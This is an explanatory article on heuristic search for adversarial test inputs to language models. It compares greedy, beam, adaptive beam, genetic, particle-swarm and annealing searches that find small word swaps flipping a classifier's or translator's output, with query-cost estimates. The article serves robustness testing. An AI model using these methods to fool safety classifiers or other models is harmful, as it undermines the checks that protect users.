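# Heuristic search for adversarial test inputs to language models: how well it optimises and how to attribute its gains

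## What a search for failing inputs consists of

Adversarial testing of language software changes a text in small ways that should not affect the software's answer, then checks whether the answer becomes wrong. The software may be a classifier, which gives a text a label such as "negative", or a translator or assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM). A sentence has far more small variants than anyone can try, so testers use a search algorithm to choose the changes. The algorithm is nearly always heuristic, meaning that it looks for promising changes but is not guaranteed to find the best ones.

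In a typical failure, reported in *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT labelled a piece of financial text negative with a stated confidence of 91%. When "want" and "debates" were replaced with "hope" and "discussions", it labelled the text positive with a confidence of 96%. Translation software fails in the same way. *BASFuzz* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, describes a contract clause that permits one party to terminate. After a slight rewording, comparable to swapping "unter Bedingungen" ("under conditions") and "in Fällen" ("in cases"), the software's translation obliged that party to terminate.

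The subject is still relevant to newer models. Tran (2026) presents *perturber*, a software service that applies one meaning-preserving change per call from a catalogue of 68, and writes that such variants "routinely move model answers". This is more a premise than a finding, since Tran evaluates the tool and not any model's robustness.

Terms vary across this literature. Below, the original text is the *seed*, a changed version of it is a *test input* (many papers write "adversarial example"), and the system the testers are trying to break is the *model under test*.

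### The four parts of a test

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) divide every such test into a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. Their Python library, *TextAttack*, implements 16 published methods. In their example, a sentiment classifier built on BERT, an early language model that is small by today's standards, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%.

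The goal function defines what counts as success. For a classifier, that may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label; for a translator, it may be an output that shares no word with the original output. The goal function also gives a number for how close an input has come to success, which can guide the search. It helps to separate these two functions. The rule that identifies a failure is the *oracle*, and the number that the search tries to raise is the *score*. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing LLM applications, takes the two as separate inputs, along with a set of features and the constraints on those features.

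The transformation determines which edits are possible. It may swap a word for a thesaurus entry, delete a word, or imitate a typing error. Most work concerns word swaps, and the substitutes come from a few sources, each with a known weakness. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that a synonym list often gives no way to determine which sense of a word the sentence uses. Word embeddings, which represent words as points in space and place words from similar contexts close together, put "east" near "west"; a correction called counter-fitting pushes such pairs apart. A language model that fills in a blank takes the context into account but is slower.

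Constraints reject edits that change the input too much. They may require a replacement word to have the same part of speech as the original, cap the share of words changed, set a minimum similarity in meaning, or forbid changes to *stop words* such as "the" and "and".

The search method determines the order in which to try the remaining edits and which partly changed texts to keep editing. Common choices are greedy search, beam search and genetic algorithms.

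Three methods in these terms, the first two as Morris and colleagues implemented them:

| | TextFooler | MORPHEUS | BASFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | any wrong label | lowest translation quality | translation quality below a threshold |
| Transformation | swap for a neighbour in counter-fitted embeddings | swap for another inflection of the word | swap for a synonym, near-synonym, or broader or narrower term |
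| Constraints | word and sentence similarity, same part of speech, no stop words | no stop words | ten candidates closest in meaning, no stop words |
| Search method | greedy, most important words first | greedy | beam search with simulated annealing |

Transformation and constraints together define the *search space*, the set of all test inputs that a search could reach from one seed. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write it as

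S(x) = { T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) holds for every constraint j },

where x is the seed and T(x) is an edited version. The search method does not appear in the formula. A tester can therefore combine any search method with any search space, and a method with looser constraints may break more seeds simply because its space contains more failures.

### The score

For a classifier, Yoo and colleagues use

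score(x') = 1 − F_y(x'),

where F_y(x') is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y on the test input x'. In the ChatGPT case, if the confidences for the two labels sum to one, the two swaps raised the score from 0.09 to 0.96. The formula assumes that y is still the correct label after the edit. If a swap has changed what the sentence means, the score can rise with no fault in the model.

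LLMs complicate this because software that calls one through an API often receives only text. In their 2024 tests, Xiao and colleagues worked around this by instructing the model to print its confidence in each label to three decimal places. The search then uses the printed number, which may not match the probability the model assigns to the label internally.

A translation has no single correct label, so testers replace the probability with a loss that measures how far the output is from a reference text. This loss is usually based on BLEU, which calculates the share of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result when the output is shorter than the reference. The score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical wording. Xiao and colleagues' BASFuzz maximises negative BLEU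 and counts a failure when BLEU drops below 0.2.

The choice of reference affects how far a seed starts from the failure threshold. BASFuzz compares the model's output with a human reference translation, whereas the BLEU goal in TextAttack compares it with the model's own output on the unchanged seed. Every seed in TextAttack therefore starts with a score at or near 1. In BASFuzz, a seed that the model translates in unusual wording may start close to the threshold, so a small drop in score is enough to cross it.

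### The size of the search space

Suppose a seed has W words that the test may change and each has T substitutes. Each word then offers T + 1 options: keep it, or take one of the substitutes. The choices are independent, so they multiply to (T + 1)^W combinations, and one of these is the seed itself. That leaves

(T + 1)^W − 1

test inputs, the formula that Yoo and colleagues give. A small example from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, can be counted by hand. In "I love this movie", let "love" have the substitutes "like" and "favor", and "movie" the substitutes "film" and "picture". Two changeable words with two substitutes each give 3² − 1 = 8 test inputs.

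With 20 words and 10 substitutes for each, the count is 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Trying every variant at a thousand queries a second would take some 21 billion years. In real seeds, the number of substitutes varies from word to word. If word i has T_i substitutes, the count is the product of (T_i + 1) over all words, minus one, and it grows just as fast.

BASFuzz has 10 substitutes per word, and it edits the instruction to the model along with the text. The instruction "Please translate the following German sentence into English:" has six changeable words, since "the" and "into" cannot be changed. Each of the six can stay as it is or take one of its 10 substitutes, so together they can multiply the number of possible inputs by 11⁶, or about 1.8 million.

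Leaving out stop words greatly shrinks the search space. Xiao and colleagues give the reduction as a factor of (1 − ρ)^n for a sentence of n words, where ρ is the share of stop words. This appears to be a mistake, because by the count above the exponent falls from n to (1 − ρ)n, which makes the factor (T + 1)^(−ρn). For a sentence of 20 words, 8 of them stop words, their formula gives a reduction of about 27,000 times, while the count gives 214 million times and still leaves 3 × 10¹² test inputs.

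### Three tasks that look alike

"Finding an adversarial example" can mean any of three problems:

- *Any failure*: find some test input in the search space that the oracle counts as a failure, and stop.
- *Fewest changes*: among all failing inputs, find the one closest to the seed.
- *Highest score*: find the input with the largest score in the whole space. Liu and colleagues state this one formally, as choosing at most one substitute for each word so as to maximise the score.

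A search method can find failing inputs for many seeds but make larger edits than necessary. Yoo and colleagues tested a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews by replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. Particle swarm optimisation, which evolves a whole population of texts, found failing inputs for 74.9% of the seeds, compared with 67.3% for beam search with a beam width of 8. But on the seeds where every method in the comparison succeeded, particle swarm changed 9.67% of the words on average, and beam search only 4.46%. Particle swarm is therefore the better choice of the two for estimating how many seeds can fail, and beam search for finding the smallest change that causes a failure.

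The highest-score task also differs from the other two. With two labels, any score above 0.5 is a failure, so a search that stops there may miss an input that scores 0.99. With three or more labels, a search that finds the highest-scoring input can still miss a failure. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 on one input and gives two wrong labels 0.30 each. That input scores 0.60, although the model is right. If the model gives the correct label 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50 on another input, it is wrong, but the input scores only 0.55.

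The tasks also differ in how much evidence an answer needs. One failing input is enough to show that a failure exists. To show that three is the minimum number of changes that causes a failure, a tester has to rule out every input with one or two changes. For a seed of 20 words with 10 substitutes per word, that is 19,200 inputs.

Papers do not always make clear which task their method solves. The BASFuzz paper first defines robustness testing as the fewest-changes problem, then gives its objective as maximising the loss. However, its algorithm stops as soon as one of the candidates it has kept is a failing input, so it searches for any failure. The edits are small, at 3.748% of words on average, probably because each round changes one more word and the search stops early. No step in the loop minimises the number of changes.

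*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) handles the tasks one after the other. It swaps random words for synonyms until the label flips, then restores some of the original words. It spends its remaining queries improving the failing input by reducing the number of changed words, bringing the meaning closer to the original, removing grammatical errors and making the text more fluent. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that starting from a heavily altered text wastes queries and harms quality. It starts from the seed instead and first looks for the small group of words that keeps the prediction from changing.

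### How testers measure a search

The *success rate* is the fraction of seeds tried for which the search finds a failure. It measures performance only on the any-failure task.

*Queries per success* is the average number of calls to the model under test for each failure found. It can count only the queries used on seeds that produced failures, or the queries used on all seeds. Suppose that 60 of 100 seeds each produce a failure after 100 queries, and the other 40 each use 500 queries without producing one. The first method gives 100 queries per success, and the second gives 433. Some papers also report the time per success, which includes the search method's own computation.

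The *share of words changed*, or change rate, is the fraction of positions in the text where the test input differs from the seed. Papers usually average it over successes only. This can make a weak method look better than it is, because the method may succeed only on easy seeds, where one swap is enough. Yoo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing quality only on the seeds where every method succeeded.

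*Perplexity* stands for fluency. A separate language model reads the text and gives each word a probability p in view of the words before it, and for n words

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1}) ).

A perplexity of 100 means that the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from 100 equally likely words. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text. Perplexity depends on the seed and on the language model used to measure it, so Yoo and colleagues report the percentage change from seed to test input.

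*Semantic similarity* is usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. BASFuzz uses it to compare single words when choosing substitutes. Yoo and colleagues use it to compare whole texts, which they embed with the Universal Sentence Encoder. A high value suggests that the meaning is preserved, but only a reader can confirm that a counted failure is real.

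### Why queries are scarce

Most of this work assumes *black-box* access, in which the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. *White-box* methods also use the model's gradients, which show how the output would shift with small changes to each part of the input. Companies that sell access to an LLM rarely expose gradients. Guo and colleagues note that most real interfaces also return no confidence scores, so the tester sees only the final label. The search's score then has only two values, and it cannot distinguish a swap that brought the model close to an error from one that did nothing.

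Every query to a large model takes time, and on a commercial service it costs money. On Czech-to-English translation with Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, BASFuzz needed 149 queries and 284 seconds per success, or about 1.9 seconds per query. It succeeded on 64.6% of 1,000 seeds, which comes to at least 51 hours of running time for one model and one language pair. Xiao and colleagues ran each experiment six times. They left genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation out of the comparison because these took more than 500 minutes per success.

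Testers therefore often set a *query budget*, the maximum number of queries for each seed, and these budgets vary widely. Yoo and colleagues plotted success on Yelp reviews for budgets of up to 20,000 queries, while Liang and colleagues allow 100. If a seed has 20 words and each word has 10 substitutes, 200 test inputs differ from the seed by a single word, and a search limited to 100 queries can try at most half of them.

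## Greedy search, beam search and population methods

A few hundred queries can cover only a tiny part of the search space, so search methods differ mainly in which candidate texts they test. The method that needs the fewest queries settles one word at a time and never revises a choice. Methods that use more queries test swaps at every word before choosing one, or develop several partly changed texts in parallel.

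In the counts below, W is again the number of changeable words and T the number of substitutes for each. Each word can change only once, a rule that Yoo and colleagues apply to every method they compare. The counts exclude the one query that scores the seed. They are upper limits because every method stops early if it finds a failure.

### Greedy search with a word ranking

The cheapest common method decides in advance which words to try first:

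1. Estimate how important each word of the seed is to the model's answer, and sort the words by importance. This is the *word importance ranking*.
2. Take the highest-ranked word not yet tried, and query the current text with each of that word's T substitutes.
3. Keep the substitute that gives the highest score. If the result is a failure, stop.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2, until no words are left.

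The search visits each word once, so it needs at most W·T queries after the ranking. If the ranking takes one query per word, a seed of 20 words with 10 substitutes each needs at most 220 queries.

The code of TextAttack offers five rankings, which differ greatly in what they spend before the first substitution:

| Ranking | Measure of importance | Cost before the first substitution |
|---|---|---|
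| Mask | score after a marker for "unknown word" replaces the word | W queries |
| Delete | score after removal of the word | W queries |
| PWWS | effect of masking the word, times the effect of its best swap | W + W·T queries |
| Gradient | size of the model's gradient at the word | one gradient calculation |
| Random order | none | nothing |

PWWS ("probability weighted word saliency") uses the softmax function to convert the masking scores into positive weights that sum to one, then multiplies each weight by the score of the word's best swap. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest, so the swap usually influences the order more than the masking does.

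For the 20-word seed, PWWS uses 220 queries on the ranking alone, as many as the mask method needs for its entire search. The ranking step also records only the scores of the swaps it tests, so if one of those swaps already makes the model fail, the search does not detect this until it reaches that word and tests the swap again. This helps explain why PWWS used more queries than full greedy search, which has no ranking step, in 8 of Yoo and colleagues' 15 experiments.

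The gradient ranking is fast but requires white-box access. It also assumes that the loss is almost linear around the seed and that the other words stay fixed while it evaluates one of them. Roth and colleagues consider these assumptions unlikely to hold in most cases. They describe a compromise that uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, then queries only those.

Comparing ranked word orders with a random order tests whether ranking is worth the queries it uses. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, ranking words by masking or deleting them did better than random order at all but the smallest query budgets. Random order did better at the smallest budgets because it was already testing swaps while the other two methods were still ranking words.

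For very long inputs, TextAttack can restrict both the ranking and the search to the first N words. This limits the computation, but if the input opens with a long instruction, the search may never reach the text that follows.

All these rankings fix the order of replacement before the first swap. This limits the search to replacing the top word, the top two, the top three and so on, so it can never replace the first and third without the second. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, note that replacing only the first and third sometimes fools a classifier when replacing all three does not. Their method first finds the best substitute for each word of the seed, which takes W·T queries. It then builds up a combination one word at a time, testing each remaining word alongside those already chosen.

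If the program reuses the scores from the first stage, the second stage adds at most W(W − 1)/2 queries, bringing the total for the 20-word seed to at most 390. The program saves queries by fixing each word's substitute according to its effect on the unchanged seed, although a different substitute might work better after other words have changed.

### Full greedy search and beam search

Full greedy search has no ranking. It tests every possible next swap before it chooses one:

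1. In the current text, make each allowed swap at each unchanged word, and query every resulting text.
2. Keep the text with the highest score. If it is a failure, stop.
3. Otherwise repeat from this text, until no unchanged words are left.

The first round takes W·T queries, the second (W − 1)·T, and so on. The total is T·W(W + 1)/2, which is of order W²·T. For the 20-word seed, the total is 2,100 queries, nearly ten times as many as the ranked search takes.

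*Beam search* does the same with several texts at once. The *beam width*, b, is the number of texts it carries from one round to the next:

1. Start with a beam that contains only the seed.
2. For each text in the beam, make each allowed swap at each unchanged word, and query every resulting text.
3. If the highest-scoring new text is a failure, stop.
4. Otherwise put the b highest-scoring new texts in the beam in place of the old ones, and go back to step 2.

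With b = 1 this is full greedy search, and TextAttack implements greedy search this way. For larger b, the first round still takes W·T queries, because the beam holds only the seed. Each later round takes up to b times as many queries as the same round of greedy search. The total is at most T·(W + b·W(W − 1)/2), which is of order b·W²·T. At TextAttack's default width of 8, the 20-word seed needs up to 15,400 queries.

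TextAttack's beam search checks only the highest-scoring new text for failure. With three or more labels, the highest-scoring text is not always the one that fails, so the search can miss a failure it has already queried.

The program also keeps duplicate texts. Swapping word 1 and then word 2 gives the same text as swapping word 2 and then word 1, and both copies can take up places in the beam, so a beam of width 8 may hold fewer than 8 different texts. Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode collects the new texts in a set, which removes the copies.

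### An example with four words

Suppose a seed has four changeable words with one substitute each, and call the four swaps A, B, C and D. A score above 0.5 is a failure. The scores are:

- no swap: .05
- one swap: A .30, D .28, B .25, C .10
- two swaps: BC .60, AB .35, AD .33, AC .32, BD .31, CD .29
- three or four swaps: .40 in every case

The only failing input is BC. Neither of its swaps looks promising alone: B has the third-highest score and C the lowest.

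| Round | Full greedy (b = 1) | Beam width 2 | Beam width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: test | A .30, B .25, C .10, D .28 | the same four | the same four |
| 1: keep | A | A, D | A, D, B |
| 2: test | AB .35, AC .32, AD .33 | from A: AB .35, AC .32, AD .33; from D: AD .33, BD .31, CD .29 | as for width 2, and from B: AB .35, BC .60, BD .31 |
| 2: keep | AB | AB, AD | BC is a failure: stop |
| 3: test | ABC .40, ABD .40 | from AB: ABC .40, ABD .40; from AD: ABD .40, ACD .40 | |
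| 3: keep | either one | any two | |
| 4: test | ABCD .40 | ABCD .40 | |
| Result | no failure | no failure | BC |

A search can reach BC only if it keeps B or C after the first round. Greedy search keeps only A, so every later text contains A. Beam search with width 2 also keeps D, which does not help. B ranks third, so the beam needs a width of at least 3.

The query counts are less predictable. If a program queries each different text only once, greedy search uses 10 queries and finds nothing. A beam of width 2 uses 13, querying every test input in this space except BC and BCD. A beam of width 3 uses 10, the same as greedy search, because it stops in the second round. A wider beam has a higher upper limit on queries but can use fewer on a particular seed.

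A ranked search does worse here. Each word has only one substitute, so the search tests one text per word it visits and finds BC only if B and C are the top two words in the ranking. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders, so a random order has a one-in-six chance of finding BC.

### Adaptive beam search

Xiao and colleagues designed *adaptive beam search* (ABS) to test software that runs on an LLM. ABS is part of their testing framework, AORTA, to which they also adapted 17 older methods. It differs from ordinary beam search in what it edits, how many texts it keeps, and whether it can return to an earlier text.

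Its procedure is as follows:

1. Join the prompt and the text to be classified into one input.
2. Mask each word of this input in turn, and rank the words by how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops.
3. Replace words in each text of the beam with synonyms from WordNet, skipping stop words, and query the results.
4. If one of the new texts is a failure, stop.
5. Calculate a new beam width, and keep that many of the texts with the lowest confidence in the correct label.
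6. If the best text found so far beats the worst text in the beam, put it in that text's place. Go back to step 3, for at most as many rounds as there are ranked words.

The ABS ranking formula multiplies each drop in confidence by a softmax weight, as PWWS does, but ABS computes the weight from that same drop. The product rises with the drop over the whole range from −1 to 1, so the formula gives the same order as plain masking.

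The pseudocode does not specify which word each round edits. The natural reading is that each round edits the next ranked word in every text of the beam, because the ranking is meant to fix the order and there are as many rounds as ranked words. On that reading, the search requires computation of order b·W·T, which grows linearly with input length. This saves computation, but the texts in the beam then differ mostly in which substitutes they use, whereas in ordinary beam search they can also differ in which words they change.

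#### Editing the prompt and the text together

After step 1, ABS can change words in both the instruction and the text, without distinguishing between them. The prompt for movie reviews is about 85 words long and gives the model a role, explains the task and specifies the output format. Texts in Financial Phrasebank, one of the three datasets, average about 25 words. If the prompt for that dataset is about as long as the one for movie reviews, most of the words ABS can edit are in the instruction, and the ranking alone could take about 110 queries per seed.

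Joining the prompt and the text also affects the reported size of the edits. On Financial Phrasebank, ABS changed between 1.0% and 2.1% of the words on average, depending on the model. Swapping one word in a 25-word text changes 4% of it, so these figures almost certainly count the words of the prompt as well. This makes the edits look smaller than those in studies that edit and count only the text.

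#### Changing the beam width

ABS sets the width from the share of texts in the beam that have just improved:

b = b_min + (b_max − b_min) · k/n,

where n is the number of texts in the beam and k is the number whose confidence in the correct label is lower than that of their counterparts in the previous round. Xiao and colleagues set b_min to 1 and, in most experiments, b_max to 6. They went up to 10 for longer texts and more robust models. The first round uses a fixed width.

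If three of four texts have improved, the formula gives a width of 1 + 5 × 3/4 = 4.75, which a program must round. The width is 6 if all have improved and 1 if none have. Once the beam has shrunk to a single text, k/n can only be 0 or 1, so the next width is 1 or 6.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the search should widen when it finds many improvements and concentrate on the most promising texts when it finds few. The opposite rule is also plausible, because when no text improves, the search may have reached a local optimum (a text that no single swap can improve) and might need more alternatives. ABS instead reduces the beam to one text at that point and relies on backtracking to limit the damage.

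#### Backtracking

Ordinary beam search cannot recover a text that has dropped out of the beam. Even the best text so far drops out after one round, because only texts with a further swap can enter the new beam. ABS stores the best text and can return it to the beam.

The paper gives two versions of the rule, which can lead to different beams. In the prose, ABS compares the best text from before the current round with the worst text in the new beam. In the pseudocode, ABS updates the best text with the new results before making this comparison.

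Suppose the model's confidence in the correct label was .40 for the best earlier text and is .30, .35 and .45 for the texts in the new beam. Lower is better. Under the prose rule, the old text replaces the .45 text, and the beam becomes .30, .35 and .40. Under the pseudocode, the best text is now the .30 text, so a second copy of it replaces the .45 text, leaving only two different texts in the beam. The two versions agree when every new text is worse than the best earlier one. If the new texts have .42, .45 and .50, both versions replace the .50 text with the old text at .40.

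In either version, ABS can backtrack only to the best text it has found. In the four-word example, backtracking would not help a beam of width 2, because B was never the best text. Xiao and colleagues removed the adaptive width and the backtracking in turn, and report that both raise the success rate.

### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

Before LLMs, much work on adversarial text used *population methods*, which keep dozens of texts and combine them. Two of these, a genetic algorithm from 2018 and a particle swarm from 2020, became standard baselines. Both usually keep a population of p = 60 texts and run for g = 20 rounds.

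The genetic algorithm imitates breeding:

1. Make p versions of the seed. In each, pick a word at random and give it its best substitute.
2. If the highest-scoring version is a failure, stop. Otherwise carry it over unchanged.
3. To fill each remaining place, draw two parents, with better chances for higher scores, and combine their words into a child.
4. Pick a random word in the child, query all its substitutes and keep the best.
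5. Go back to step 2, for at most g rounds.

Each child takes about T queries, so the upper limit on total queries is of order g·p·T, or about 12,000 with 10 substitutes per word. This limit does not depend on the length of the text. Beam search with a width of 8 has a higher limit for seeds with about 18 or more changeable words and a lower one for shorter seeds, whatever the number of substitutes per word.

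*Particle swarm optimisation* borrows its picture from a flock of birds in search of food. Each text is a "particle" that moves towards better texts by copying words from them:

1. Test every swap at every word of the seed, and draw p starting texts from the best swap for each word.
2. Let each text copy some words from the best version of itself so far, and some from the best text in the whole swarm. A "velocity" sets the chance of copying each word.
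3. Mutate the texts. To mutate one, query every swap at every unchanged word, find the best for each word, and draw one of these at random, favouring larger gains.
4. Stop if there is a failure. Otherwise go back to step 2, for at most g rounds.

In TextAttack's version, the chance of copying a word ranges from 4.7% to 95.3%. Mutation uses the most queries and can take W·T for a single text. The total is therefore of order g·p·W·T queries, or up to 240,000 for the 20-word seed.

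*LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) is a later variant designed to make this search faster. It draws some of the starting velocities from a Lévy flight, a random walk that mixes many short steps with occasional long jumps, so that the texts spread out more. Its mutation step is greedy and takes the best swap found anywhere in the text, whereas the older method draws one at random.

LEAP also adapts each text's *inertia*, the weight of its previous velocity when it moves. In the version that TextAttack now includes, a text with a below-average score gets

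inertia = 0.2 + 0.6 · (score − lowest score) / (average score − lowest score),

with the lowest and average scores taken from the starting population. The worst texts get the least inertia and follow the best texts most readily. The others get a random value between 0.5 and 0.8.

On AG's News, a dataset of news articles, LEAP took 70 seconds per test case against a BERT classifier, compared with 178 for the older particle swarm and 205 for an improved genetic algorithm. When the Lévy value for a starting velocity exceeds an ordinary random draw, the LEAP paper uses the Lévy value, but the TextAttack implementation uses the ordinary draw.

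Despite these gains, the methods were still impractical for word-by-word tests of LLMs. Xiao and colleagues reported times of over 500 minutes per test case, which the query counts help to explain. At BASFuzz's rate of 1.9 seconds per query, 500 minutes allows about 16,000 queries, not far above the genetic algorithm's limit for 10 substitutes per word.

Population methods are still used to test LLM applications when the search does not work word by word. *STELLAR* describes each test by features such as its style, its content and how its wording is perturbed, and evolves combinations of these features. On three question-answering systems, it found an average of 2.5 times, and up to 4.3 times, as many failures as existing methods.

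A successor, STELLAR-D, also rewards tests for being unlike earlier ones and periodically replaces tests that do not fail. According to *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), guided search exposed substantially more failing inputs than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all configurations. Both systems look for many failures of an application, so these results do not show that population methods would now be a good choice for word-level search, which looks for one failure near a given seed.

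### Choosing a method

The length of the input matters most, because the costs grow at different rates. With 10 substitutes per word, the upper limits are:

| Method | Order of cost | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with mask ranking | W·T | 220 | 440 |
| Full greedy | W²·T | 2,100 | 8,200 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b·W²·T | 15,400 | 62,800 |
| Genetic algorithm | g·p·T | about 12,000 | about 12,000 |
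| Particle swarm | g·p·W·T | about 240,000 | about 480,000 |

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for inputs of one or two sentences, and greedy search with a ranking for inputs longer than a few sentences. When success on long inputs matters more than saving compute, they suggest beam search or particle swarm. Their evidence comes from BERT and the LSTM, an older type of network, and both take far less compute to query than an LLM.

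For LLM software, the prompt counts towards the input length if the search can edit it. Adding an 85-word prompt to a 25-word text makes the input 4.4 times as long. If the share of changeable words stays the same, the limit for ranked greedy search also grows 4.4 times, while the limits for full greedy and beam search grow about 19 times. This favours ranked greedy search, or a beam search that follows a ranking, as ABS does.

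Even for short texts, a method can need too many queries to be practical. At 1.9 seconds per query, reaching the query limit for the 20-word seed would take about 7 minutes with ranked greedy search, just over an hour with full greedy search, 8 hours with beam search and more than 5 days with particle swarm. Many searches stop far sooner, but a search that never finds a failure can run to the limit. With only 100 queries, full greedy search could not finish its first round on this seed, while ranked greedy search could still test all the substitutes for its top eight words.

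The ranked method has a clear disadvantage when the aim is to find failures with few changes, because it changes the next word on its list even when a swap elsewhere would have more effect. On Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, Yoo and colleagues found that greedy search with a mask ranking changed 9.0% of the words on average, compared with 11.2% in random order. Full greedy search changed 4.8%, only slightly more than beam search with a width of 8. It used about 15% as many queries per success as the beam search, so it is often the better choice when small edits matter and the query limit allows more than a ranked search.

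## Simulated annealing and its combination with beam search

Greedy search and beam search score new texts and keep the best. *Simulated annealing* keeps one text at a time and sometimes replaces it with a worse one, so it can leave a local optimum. The method dates from 1983 and is named after a metalworking process in which hot metal cools slowly and settles into a stable state.

### The annealing procedure

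Two texts are *neighbours* if a single edit turns one into the other. Annealing moves from neighbour to neighbour:

1. Start from the seed and set the *temperature*, T, to a starting value.
2. Pick a neighbour of the current text at random and query it.
3. If the neighbour has a higher score, move to it.
4. If its score is lower by an amount d, move to it with probability exp(−d/T). Otherwise stay.
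5. Lower the temperature and go back to step 2, until the search finds a failure or reaches its limit.

For step 4, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and makes the move if the number is below exp(−d/T). The chance of a move depends on both the loss and the temperature:

| Loss in score | T = 1 | T = .1 | T = .05 | T = .01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| .05 | 95% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
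| .10 | 90% | 37% | 14% | 0.005% |
| .30 | 74% | 5% | 0.2% | practically never |

The search wanders almost at random when the temperature is much higher than the usual loss in score, and accepts almost nothing but improvements when the temperature is much lower. The right temperature therefore depends on the scale of the score. If a tester measures BLEU from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the same drop in quality is a hundred times larger, and the temperature has to rise by the same factor. *RPEG* (2026), a system for training reasoning models at lower cost, avoids this problem in its search for a good configuration by dividing the loss by the size of the current score. A fall from .50 to .45 then counts the same as a fall from 50 to 45.

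The usual cooling schedule multiplies the temperature by a constant slightly below 1 after each step. With a starting value of .5 and a factor of .9, the temperature is about .06 after 20 steps. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), which compares annealing with greedy search for optimisation by LLM agents, uses this schedule. It notes that annealing reaches the global optimum if the cooling is slow enough.

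Each annealing step takes one query, whereas full greedy search queries every neighbour before it moves. On a seed with 20 changeable words and 10 substitutes for each, annealing could take 200 steps with the queries that greedy search uses in one round. Many of those steps will not improve the text. The search may also end on a worse text than one it found earlier, so a program should store the best text it has seen.

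### Restoring a word

In the four-word example of the previous section, greedy search missed the only failing input, BC, because it had moved to AB (.35) and could only add swaps. Suppose annealing has also arrived at AB. Restoring the first word gives B, which scores .10 lower, at .25. At a temperature of .05, the search accepts this move with probability exp(−2), or .135. Adding C to B then gives BC, the failing input.

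This route requires a move that puts the original word back. Such moves also allow a route without any loss, from AB to ABC (.40) and then to BC by restoring the first word. If the search picks each of a text's four neighbours with equal probability, it has a 6.25% chance of taking this route in its next two steps, compared with 0.85% for the route through B. Even greedy search would find BC if it could restore words and happened to choose ABC over ABD, which has the same score. In this example, being able to restore words helps the search reach BC more than being willing to accept a loss.

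A small change to the scores makes annealing necessary. If every text with three or four swaps scored .30 instead of .40, all four neighbours of AB would be worse than AB, and a search that accepts only improvements would stop there. At a temperature of .05, annealing would accept a proposed move to B with probability .135 and one to ABC with probability .37. B and ABC are each one step from BC.

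Many text searches let each word change only once, which rules out restoring moves. Under that rule, annealing can reach BC in the original example only if its first two swaps are B and C, in either order. Every first and second swap in the example raises the score, so annealing accepts whichever swap it draws, at any temperature. It therefore finds BC one time in six, as often as a ranked search with a random word order.

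When a language model writes the edits, reversing an edit may be possible but less likely than making it. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) describes this problem for a method in which an LLM revises practice tasks and an annealing-like rule accepts or rejects the revisions. An exact version of that rule would correct for the difference between the two probabilities. Word swaps can avoid the problem, because a program can propose every single-word change with equal probability.

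### Annealing over word order: BESA and ATGSL

Two methods from before 2025 applied annealing to text classifiers. Both first find a good substitute for a word by querying the candidates, then use annealing to decide which words to replace.

Yang, Liu and colleagues designed *BESA* (2021) to avoid the fixed order of a word ranking. BESA masks each word and uses BERT to suggest replacements. It discards those that differ in part of speech or change the meaning too much, then keeps, for each word, the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label. Finally, it sorts the words by the effect of their substitutes.

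The annealing stage minimises

y = P(correct label) + 0.01 × number of changed words,

so a swap has to lower the probability by more than .01 to count as an improvement. The search makes 20 attempts at each temperature. It tries the top-ranked word first and then draws at random from a widening range of positions in the ranking. It stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.

Yang and colleagues compared BESA with five other methods on 1,000 texts per dataset. Their closest comparison is BAE, which also takes substitutes from BERT but replaces words in a fixed order. With BERT as the model under test, the results were:

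| Dataset | Success: BAE | Success: BESA | Words changed: BAE | Words changed: BESA | Seconds: BAE | Seconds: BESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.9% | 99.8% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 7,580 | 56,251 |
| QNLI | 92.7% | 98.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 2,458 | 23,448 |
| MR | 83.2% | 97.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% | 1,945 | 6,373 |
| SNLI | 98.9% | 99.3% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 1,022 | 3,864 |
| SST-2 | 90.6% | 98.8% | 13.3% | 12.2% | 1,116 | 2,820 |

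BESA found more failures with fewer changes, but took 2.5 to 9.5 times as long. It was faster than particle swarm optimisation, which took 53,699 seconds on MR. On IMDB, where reviews average 236 words, particle swarm optimisation completed only 73 texts in a week.

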